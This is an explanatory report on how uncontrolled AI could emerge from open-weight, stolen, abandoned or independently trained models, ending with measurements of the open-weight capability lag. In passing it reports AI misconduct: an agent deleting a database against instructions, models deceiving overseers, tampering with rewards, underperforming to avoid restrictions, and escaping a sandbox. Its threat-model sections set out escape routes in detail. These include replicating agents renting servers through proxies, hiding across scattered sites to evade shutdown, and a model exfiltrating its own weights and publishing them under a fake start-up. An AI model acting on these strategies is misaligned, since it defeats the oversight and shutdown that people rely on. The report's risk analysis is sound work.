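# How uncontrolled AI could arise outside frontier laboratories

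## What uncontrolled AI outside the laboratories means

Uncontrolled AI is an AI system that keeps acting while no person or organization can reliably stop or correct it. Much of the research on preventing it starts with the frontier laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable models. This research argues that they would meet the danger first and could contain or align such a system before anyone else had one. Uncontrolled AI could also arise elsewhere, from models that anyone can download, stolen models, and weaker models that other people train or combine.

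In an ordinary case, a person downloads a language model that its developer has published for anyone to use. She rents two servers, installs the model on them, and connects it to a program that lets it browse the web, run code and keep notes. She tells it to earn money by selling small pieces of software and gives it an account that pays the server bill automatically. She then leaves the system unattended, and it keeps running for as long as the account has money in it.

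This case involves no containment breach, because the developer released the model on purpose. Lab containment means the measures a developer uses to keep a model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its actions inside systems the developer controls. A containment breach occurs when a model, or a copy of its weights, gets out of those systems against the developer's wishes. The developer here has no way of knowing that the two servers exist. The operator may have broken a term of the licence, but licences do little to restrain people. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

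At first the system is only unattended, because the hosting company can still switch off the servers, the bank can close the account, and the operator can log back in. It becomes uncontrolled when those options stop being reliable because the operator has thrown away the passwords, nobody at the hosting company knows what the machines are doing, or the system has used its earnings to rent more machines under other names.

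### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, uses a stricter definition, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its section on loss of control covers the active kind, in which a system's own actions undermine oversight, but not the passive kind, in which people come to depend so heavily on AI decisions that they can no longer intervene.

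*The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reviews 130 works and identifies 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. It places the 12 on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and uses the result to define three degrees of loss of control.

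- Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. Its upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a US government risk assessment of 2011. One example is a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people get it offline.
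- Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees, because every concrete scenario they found was more severe than a deviation.

The abandoned agent fits this scheme badly. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot show a system that is very persistent but does little harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) presents the three degrees as low on both axes, high in severity only, and high on both. The fourth combination, high persistence with low severity, has no name. An agent that sends fraudulent messages for years from machines nobody can trace would belong there, and it would still be uncontrolled AI. Early cases outside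 the laboratories may well take this form, since it does not require the power to do great damage.

### Where loss of control meets misuse

In misuse, a person directs a system towards harm and can still stop it, whereas in loss of control nobody can. The two overlap when a person starts a system that nobody can later stop, whether or not she intended that.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this case. It lists possible motives including malicious intent, the belief that less human control over AI is desirable, and an attachment to an AI system that makes people want to free it from its restrictions. It treats both how common such motives are and whether the people who hold them could succeed as very uncertain.

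Other work sets a scope that excludes this case. Uuk and colleagues assess only loss of control that no human intended, and they ask whether the developer can still predict and steer the system. That question suits a model running on the developer's own machines. The developer never had any means of steering a downloaded copy, while the person running it may control it fully.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go further and leave loss of control out of their list of risks. They do so because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has released open models. The judgment fairly reflects how little evidence there is. But Tse and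 colleagues also explain that developers cannot see how a model is used once its weights are released, which makes evidence about downloaded copies hard to collect.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do with good prompting and enough resources, and propensity is how likely it is to do it in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as requirements for loss of control, along with an environment that gives the system the opportunity, through internet access, computing power, or permission to spend money or run code.

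*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a study of frontier systems, gives a reason to distinguish capability from propensity. The systems' loss-of-control scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, all below the level the paper defines as substantial. Larger scale and better reasoning tended to raise the scores, but among the most capable systems, the ranking by score no longer matched the ranking by capability. Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar total scores but quite different combinations of misaligned motive, ability to do harm and evasion of monitoring.

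Outside a laboratory, the operator can choose the model's environment, instruct it to avoid shutdown, or retrain it until it complies. A model with no tendency of its own to escape control may therefore still end up uncontrolled, provided it has the capability.

### Weights, and what running a model takes

Training a language model means adjusting its billions or trillions of weights until its outputs are useful. The largest stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

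Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. The computing power used to run a model is called inference compute. The machine has to hold the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic with them for every piece of text it produces. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, fills about 100 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers but can fit on a rented server. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the memory needed but usually lowers quality somewhat. Tse and colleagues note that serving or retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The same limit applies to an abandoned agent, because somebody or something has to keep paying for the computing power it uses.

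An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A sub-frontier model, whether open or closed, is less capable than the best of its time. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiological images, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

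Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can transfer abilities from a closed model even if nobody has leaked the weights.

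A model on its own only produces text, and only when prompted. The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the software that turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the goal and a record of events so far, then carries out any command in the reply, such as opening a web page or running a program. It adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, repeating this loop until the goal is met or someone interrupts it. Stopping an agent therefore means stopping a program on a particular machine, which does not stop copies running elsewhere.

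### Why nobody can recall released weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as open weights. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies.

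Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's machines, so a change made there reaches every user. A downloaded model file has no connection to the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can no longer do with each downloaded copy: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

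Platforms that host models can still take a model's files down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says this is useful because it slows the spread. Removal also deters casual users, but it does nothing about copies already made, which can cross borders as easily as any other file. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

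### What containment and alignment assume

Containment works by controlling where a model runs and what it can access. It assumes that the developer, or a company bound to it, holds every working copy. Tse and colleagues adapted an existing framework for frontier AI to open releases and found that many of its protocols depended on the developer's power to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. A developer can release a content filter along with open weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off, as Casper and colleagues point out.

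Alignment training changes the model itself so that its aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. The effects are stored in the weights, so alignment can survive a download, whereas containment cannot. As a safeguard, alignment assumes that the next holder leaves the weights unchanged and that the intentions the model follows are safe. Uuk and colleagues define a system as aligned to a party when it pursues the objectives that party intends. They argue that alignment to the developer is sufficient but not necessary for the developer's control, since other safety measures might restrain an unaligned system. This is less reassuring when someone else operates the model, because a model aligned to an operator who wants it to be unstoppable is beyond everyone else's control.

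Neither strategy covers a model that someone else trained. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay about systems far beyond today's, concludes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to contain and align such systems continually, and that bad actors and "garage tinkerers" would still have to be dealt with. The essay does not explain how that could be done.

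### The routes

Five routes lead to uncontrolled AI without passing through a laboratory that still holds the system.

- Released weights: a developer publishes a model, and someone runs it, altered or unaltered, beyond the developer's reach.
- Leaked, stolen or self-published weights: an employee passes the weights on, an intruder copies them, or the model itself, working as an agent on the developer's network, sends them out.
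- Independent training below the frontier: a smaller company, a state or a private group trains its own weaker model, with whatever safeguards it chooses.
- Composite systems: someone joins several models, tools and ordinary programs into one working system whose abilities may exceed those of any part.
- Deliberate abandonment: an operator starts an agent with money and access, then gives up the means of stopping it.

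Only leaked, stolen or self-published weights involve a containment breach. A laboratory with perfect security would close that route and leave the others open.

The routes can combine, as in the opening case, which involved both released weights and abandonment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes longer chains, in which another party fine-tunes a downloaded model, combines it with other models, builds it into an agent and redistributes the result without the developer's help or knowledge. Any of the routes could lead to autonomous replication, in which an agent obtains computing resources and sets up working copies of itself without human help. This would be one of the surest ways for an unattended system to become uncontrolled, because switching off the original machine would no longer be enough to stop it.

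### What each kind of evidence can establish

Arguments and threat models can show that a sequence of events is coherent and which conditions it depends on, but not how often those conditions hold. Capability measurements can show that a given model completes a given task with a given harness and, when repeated over time, how quickly weaker models catch up. They provide little evidence about what models tend to do. They can also overstate or understate capability, since models sometimes score well through shortcuts and, in some experiments, have scored below their ability when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

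Controlled experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers remove a model's safeguards, or give it the chance to copy itself, and record what happens. Uuk and colleagues judged 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, on systems available up to mid-2025. They assessed whether each test measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result holds outside the test. No study did well on the last criterion. The overall verdict, "weakly plausible", describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. Uuk and colleagues doubt that better evidence can be obtained for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would risk letting it escape.

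Observing systems in use avoids the artificial setting of a test. A single well-documented incident proves that something can happen, but not how often it does. Incident counts are probably too low, especially for open-weight models, because no central body monitors what they do. Institutions' assessments and plans draw on all of this evidence and add little independent evidence. They can show who could cut off a server, withdraw a model or trace a copy, and which of the five routes no one has yet undertaken to watch.

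## Arguments and threat models

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how AI agents might survive and multiply without anyone controlling them. In its rogue replication threat model, METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own versions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement among the key abilities in such threat models.

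### From one set of weights to many agents

The scenario has five stages: the model weights spread, agents obtain computing power, their numbers grow, they evade shutdown, and they do harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this scenario but gave the threat a lower priority than others.

The first stage requires no skill from the AI system, because people can release, leak or steal the weights. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) expect that the weights would be on file-sharing networks by then.

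To obtain computing power, an agent has to open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a machine, install the weights and start a new copy. Segerie and Gédéon suggest testing whether the agent can continuously earn enough to rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. If a GPU rents for $1 an hour, an agent that earns less than that eventually runs out of money, while one that earns more can spend the surplus on additional copies.

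Suppose each copy of an AI agent earns $1.50 an hour, pays $1 an hour for its GPU and needs $100 to set up another copy. It can afford a new one every 200 hours, so the number of copies doubles about every eight days, and one agent becomes about a thousand in twelve weeks. These figures are invented, but they show how a small increase in earnings could turn an agent that dies out into one that spreads quickly. Segerie and Gédéon expect the growth to level off eventually.

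A rogue agent has no legal identity, which makes it harder to rent or buy chips. It might pay people to buy them in shops, found sham start-ups, or choose providers that do few checks on their customers. Competition may be a bigger obstacle, because companies can run the same open-weight model and sell the same services, which would push prices down towards the cost of the computing power. The agent would have to match those prices while also paying to stay hidden. Fraud might earn more, but it would attract police attention.

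To evade shutdown, rogue agents could work from dozens or hundreds of small sites with separate accounts and security, so that finding one site would not expose the others. Criminal and insurgent groups organised in this way have been hard to eliminate. This suggests that authorities might never find every copy, but not that the agents could hold a large share of the world's chips, because a larger operation buys more hardware, moves more money and leaves more traces.

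People disagree most about the harm a self-sustaining agent would cause. Segerie and Gédéon compare such an agent to an endemic virus, and they think people could probably stop the early versions if those became too disruptive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable replication could make loss of control permanent, because copies that hide better or earn more would outcompete the rest. This argument requires the copies to differ. Copied files are identical, so selection has little effect until agents retrain themselves, rewrite their own instructions or adopt improved versions that people have made.

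There is a reasonable case for the lower priority, because all five stages have to succeed and the first rogue agents would mostly do things that human criminals with the same models could also do. Two laboratories have also given autonomous replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that it no longer delays a model's release under OpenAI's safety framework, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the capability thresholds for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

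### The view that laboratories will meet the danger first

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, and asked several researchers why work on controlling AI focused on models inside laboratories. Most were much less worried about open models. Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) calls their position, which rests on five premises, "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem".

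1. The most capable models are closed, and the laboratories that own them stay well ahead of open-weight models.
2. Dangerous abilities and tendencies come with greater capability, so they appear first in those closed models.
3. The laboratories recognise the danger when it appears and tell others about it.
4. Every developer then stops releasing open models of that capability, either by choice or because governments require it.
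5. All this happens before an open-weight model reaches the same capability.

If all five hold, no model capable of causing a loss of control ever becomes available outside the laboratories.

The first two premises are claims about models, which researchers can test by comparing open and closed models over time. The third and fourth are predictions about how companies and governments will behave, which events could prove wrong but tests of models can't settle. The fifth compares a measurable quantity, the open-weight lag, with a guess about how fast politics can move.

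Dickson has four objections, all of them to the third and fourth premises.

First, laboratories might keep a serious problem to themselves. They had become more secretive and more concerned with profit, and even Anthropic, whose commitments Dickson considers probably the strongest, promised only to publish summaries about models it had already deployed. Anthropic has since reported that its Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Laboratories do therefore sometimes disclose serious problems, though one disclosure doesn't show how often they withhold them.

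The second objection is that researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious control risk. By early 2025, experiments had shown models deceiving their overseers and tampering with their reward signal in training. Researchers disagreed about whether this was worrying, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern. Dickson quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, doubting that developers would slow down even if they had evidence of a model trying to escape.

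Dickson's third objection is that some developers would keep releasing open models anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued that open models should be safer even against unintended self-replication, because more people can examine them. The fourth premise is especially demanding here because if one developer releases a dangerous model, it hardly matters that all the others held theirs back.

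The fourth objection is that governments have made no commitment to step in. The industry heavily opposed SB 1047, a California bill whose provisions on open models Dickson considers modest. An effective restriction would also have to apply worldwide, since companies could move their work to countries without one. Governments would have to agree on it within a lag that Dickson put at about a year. Leaks would also continue. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of a Llama model with selected researchers, and within a week anyone could get them. Dickson concludes from decades of failure to stop film and music piracy that enforcement would take extreme penalties and surveillance, which he does not recommend.

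These objections show that the third and fourth premises are weak, but not that an escape is likely. Even if both premises are false, the position's conclusion about the outcome could still be correct if open models never become capable enough or if rogue agents prove easy to suppress.

### Replies to Dickson

In a reply to Dickson's post (beginning "A few takes"), a researcher who develops techniques for controlling AI systems argues that Dickson confuses how likely researchers think careless operators are with how much of their technical work is about such operators. A technique for reducing risk is only useful to someone who wants to reduce it, so research on such techniques has to assume a willing developer. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it also confirms Dickson's practical point, because these techniques do nothing about developers who are unwilling to use them. The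 researcher also argues that the world is safer if at least the more powerful developers keep their own models controlled or aligned, since those models could help defend against the others.

Another commenter points out that a released model can become more capable later, which all five premises miss. When Meta released Llama-3-405B in July 2024, nobody knew a cheap way to turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. By February 2025, someone could do it by fine-tuning the model on about 1,000 worked examples. A laboratory might therefore test an open model, find it harmless and release it, and a technique discovered at the frontier a year later could make it dangerous. Stopping new releases would then be too late, because the model would already be public.

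The commenter concludes that release decisions should depend on how much computing power went into training a model and how well it predicts text, rather than on what it can do on the day of release. A second commenter objects that policymakers would never adopt such a technical measure as text prediction, and that a limit on training computing power would come too late for Llama 3. The second commenter proposes drawing a firm line before any open model can replicate and adapt fully on its own. That line is easier to explain, but it depends on the capability tests that the first commenter distrusts.

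### How the frontier lead could stop mattering

The first premise is about relative capability, but the danger may depend on absolute capability. Suppose an agent needs a fixed level of capability to support itself. Even if the laboratories always stayed a year ahead of open models, open models would reach that level a year after the laboratories did. The lead would only give the world time to prepare.

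*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes how uncontrolled AI could arise outside frontier laboratories. Much AI policy assumes what Kembery calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which capable models need huge, expensive data centres. Under this paradigm, regulators have few developers to watch, the computing power used in training gives advance warning of what a model may be able to do, and governments can find and count the physical chips. Kembery identifies five technology pathways, abbreviated as SHADOW, that weaken these assumptions.

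- Small models need so little computing power that they fall below regulatory thresholds, and many more people can afford to train and run them.
- Hidden models are ones that developers can train without being noticed.
- Augmented models gain abilities from additions made after the original training.
- Decentralised processes use computing power outside the large, easily tracked data centres.
- Open-weight models let people start from a finished model instead of training their own.

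The pathways reinforce one another. Someone who starts with an open-weight model needs less computing power, which also makes the work easier to hide.

Kembery cites an estimate that, for small models, the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, which would reduce it about 140-fold in five years. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is 5.3 to 13 months, which corresponds to a five-year reduction of between about 25-fold and 2,500-fold. Kembery also cites a projection that the cost of training to any given level falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years. Training a model in 2029 to match the best models of 2024 would then cost about as much as a family car.

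A small change in the assumed rate changes the result greatly, and Kembery warns that progress could reach a ceiling. Kembery also suggests that large models could automate research into more efficient methods, which would make small models cheaper. If so, frontier laboratories would speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities by advancing their own models, even without releasing any weights.

### Free weights without the machines to run them

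In a different reply to Dickson, a commenter accepts that weak actors can get the weights but questions whether they would have the hardware to run them. The commenter draws on a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reading it as assuming that major states will build or steal frontier AI whatever anyone does. If so, inference compute separates the strong from the weak. Releasing the weights doesn't give a small group any chips, so open release may make less difference than it seems to.

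The force of this objection depends on what the rogue system is for. It is strong against plans that need a great many copies working at once, such as competing with a laboratory's research or running a large share of the world's online fraud. At Segerie and Gédéon's price of $1 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPUs running all year would cost about $88 million. If each copy of the model needed 25 GPUs, 10,000 copies would take 250,000 GPUs and cost about $2.2 billion. Sharing each installation among several agents would lower the cost, while using the newest chips would raise it. Either way, an operation on that scale needs suppliers, electricity and a large flow of money, all of which investigators can trace.

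Stealing computing power would avoid the need to pay for it, but the theft could still be noticed. Machines that can run the largest models are valuable, so their owners have good reason to investigate unexpected use. Ordinary computers with good graphics cards get less attention, but they can run only smaller models.

Other plans need only persistence, which one working copy can provide. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. At $1 an hour, that costs $8,760 a year, less than many people earn from a part-time job, so a lack of computing power cannot rule out an agent of this size. It is unclear whether such a small model could reliably earn the money, stay hidden and repair its own faults for years, and the price of GPUs has little bearing on that.

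Segerie and Gédéon suggest that an agent might also go without computing power for a time, hibernating on someone's computer and starting again later. A dormant file would allow a system to return after an apparently successful shutdown, although it is not yet uncontrolled AI because it is not acting.

*Personality Self-Replicators* looks at agents like OpenClaw, which consist of an open-source program and a few text files containing their instructions and memory. These agents send their requests to a language model that runs elsewhere. To copy itself, such an agent copies only the text files, which is far easier than moving the weights of a frontier model. But the agent depends on outside services, and a company that provides the model can cut it off. An agent that could switch providers, or fall back on a small model of its own, would be harder to stop.

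The commenter who raised the objection also points out that some harms need hardly any computing power. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon and help with laboratory errors needs only a few answers. That is misuse rather than loss of control, but it means limits on computing power do not cover every danger from open weights.

### A model that publishes its own weights

In most of these scenarios, the rogue system has to find and pay for its own machines. Goedecke's *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* describes how it could get other people to do both.

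Goedecke also starts from the difficulty of getting enough computing power. In early discussions of AI escape, people imagined a program that could run on any ordinary computer, but a model like Claude Mythos might need twenty or thirty of the latest GPUs. Few data centres could run it, and it would occupy millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so somebody would notice.

Companies compete to offer every strong new open-weight model to their customers. A model working as an agent inside a laboratory could take advantage of this. It could gain access to its own weights, perhaps by breaking into the laboratory's internal network, then upload them and announce them as the product of an unknown start-up, creating a website and a social media account for the start-up if necessary. Hosting companies would then install the model, and users would connect it to their tools and pay for every hour it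 runs. The laboratory would probably recognise its own model before long, but by then copies would be widespread.

Goedecke considers getting the weights the hardest step, because the files are very large and laboratories guard them closely. The plan also requires a model that behaves as though it wants to spread. Goedecke thinks this behavior could develop as training gives models stronger personalities.

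The later steps are more plausible, because each has a precedent among human developers. DeepSeek was relatively unknown before it published its first open-weight model, and hosting companies adopt new models quickly. A false identity might soon be exposed, but it only needs to last until people have downloaded the weights.

It is less clear whether a model that published its own weights would be uncontrolled AI. A hosting company would run each copy and could switch it off, and users could end the jobs it was doing for them. The copies would share no memory of the escape and might have no common plan. Goedecke still calls it an escape because nobody could turn off all the copies together. Publication by itself would put the model in the same position as any other open-weight model. But thousands of machines would then run a model with whatever tendencies made it publish itself, and the people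 running them would not know its history.

Measuring security by who can reach the weights from outside misses this route. In Goedecke's scenario, the thief is already inside the network, and the laboratory gave it access for its work.

### Whether it matters if rogue agents fall behind

Segerie and Gédéon wrote their post because they thought people were neglecting autonomous replication. Laboratories tested for it, but almost nobody was asking what to do about open-source development, and in their experience the people in power did not know about the threat. They estimated a 60 percent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if agents could replicate, hide, resist shutdown and adapt fully.

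Critics on LessWrong replied that the threat deserved less attention, mainly because rogue agents would fall behind the laboratories. Such agents would have to put much of their effort into avoiding detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the laboratories improved their models, with only a fraction of the computing power. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI systems access to sensitive work, including AI research. Any misaligned systems among them would be in a much better position to do serious damage. On this view, autonomous replication is useful mainly as a benchmark. An AI system that cannot rent a server and support itself probably cannot do anything worse, so a failed test is reassuring, but passing the test does not mean replication is the main danger.

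This argument is a good answer to the fear that rogue agents would overtake everyone else, but it assumes that the laboratories keep advancing. Other participants in the debate asked what would happen if governments or companies decided to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous. Human projects need employees, offices and large data centres, so inspectors can find them and make them stop. Rogue agents would ignore any agreement to slow down and could use the pause to catch up. Fear of this might also discourage countries from making such an agreement.

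The critics answered that a world able to enforce a slowdown could also cut rogue agents off from most of their computing power. That seems right for large operations, which need the same chips that inspectors would be counting. It is less certain for small ones, because finding every rented server is harder than supervising a few dozen companies. Small operations are therefore more likely to survive a crackdown, but their slow progress would leave them less able to exploit a pause.

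The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. The critics are mostly concerned with human extinction or an AI takeover, which an agent far behind the frontier could hardly bring about. Such an agent could still defraud people and break into poorly defended systems for years. Frontier models might help defenders fix the weaknesses such agents exploit, but hospitals, small companies and public offices are often slow to repair even well-known flaws.

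Some participants thought early rogue agents might do some good by giving the world a visible warning before anything worse happened. Segerie and Gédéon say their main uncertainty is whether convincing warnings will come before the point of no return. People might also get used to low-level harm from rogue agents, as they have with spam and ordinary computer viruses.

### Where the reasoning runs out

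The rogue replication scenario has five stages, and its overall likelihood depends heavily on probabilities for each stage that the argument cannot establish. If each stage had an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding, all five would succeed about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, all five would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Thoughtful people could defend either figure for most stages.

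Those calculations also cover only one attempt, and there would be many. Dickson argues that somebody will try any possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive. In April 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but it showed that at least one person was willing to try. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts would be more than 99 percent.

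The attempts would not be independent, though, because they would use the same few open-weight models and meet the same obstacles. If none of those models could support itself, all 500 attempts would fail. If one could, the first operator to succeed could publish the method, and many others would follow. The risk therefore depends more on whether any available model can support itself than on how many people try.

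Reasoning alone can establish that a lead at the frontier does not stop weaker models from reaching a fixed level of danger, and that an agent that needs only to persist can manage with far less computing power than one that needs to operate at scale. Determining how capable an agent must be to support itself requires evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions an estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take weeks, and contrasts this with GPT-5, which in 2025 could complete software tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. Later models have gone well past two hours, but success at software tasks is only a rough guide to whether an agent could earn money, hide and recover from its own mistakes.

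## Measurements of models below the frontier

Nobody knows exactly how capable an agent must be to support itself, but researchers can measure how soon models outside frontier laboratories reach each new level of ability. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The result depends heavily on which tests researchers use and what they count as equal performance.

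### Estimates of the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months on average. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The four-month figure is the average time between those two dates.

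"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The choice of standard matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But its uncertainty range ran from 148 to 159, so it could count as level with newer closed models under the generous standard.

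The gap averaged 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Estimates from the same index are therefore four, six or seven months, depending on how the gap is measured.

Epoch warned that four months could understate the gap. Laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves, and open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by roughly four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

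In 2024, Epoch estimated that open models lagged by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from the change of method, and the two numbers are not a record of open models catching up.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out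 a whole attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The study covered only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also warns against assuming that open models will soon match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

Several groups examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, so it is a good test of how much the choice of measure matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models by finding the earliest one that scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

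| Yardstick | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

Estimates from late 2026 differ even more. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compares them on one fixed version of an index so that changes in the tests don't distort the result. His figures, in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, show Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a closed model released only 64 days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the same Kimi model scores 47 on the current Artificial Analysis index, while the leading closed model,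 Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Both comparisons can be right, because an open model may quickly match an earlier closed model and still be far below the newest one.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Anyone outside a laboratory could run the model the same way. For the closed models, CAISI used versions without the companies' usual filters, so that refusals wouldn't lower the capability scores.

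To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from human examinations. The method gives each AI model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve the same task about 91 percent of the time. The overall comparison included 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

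A single capability score does not show how a model's performance varies by task. GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed models on science questions but well behind them on longer practical work.

| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
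| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing faults in software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

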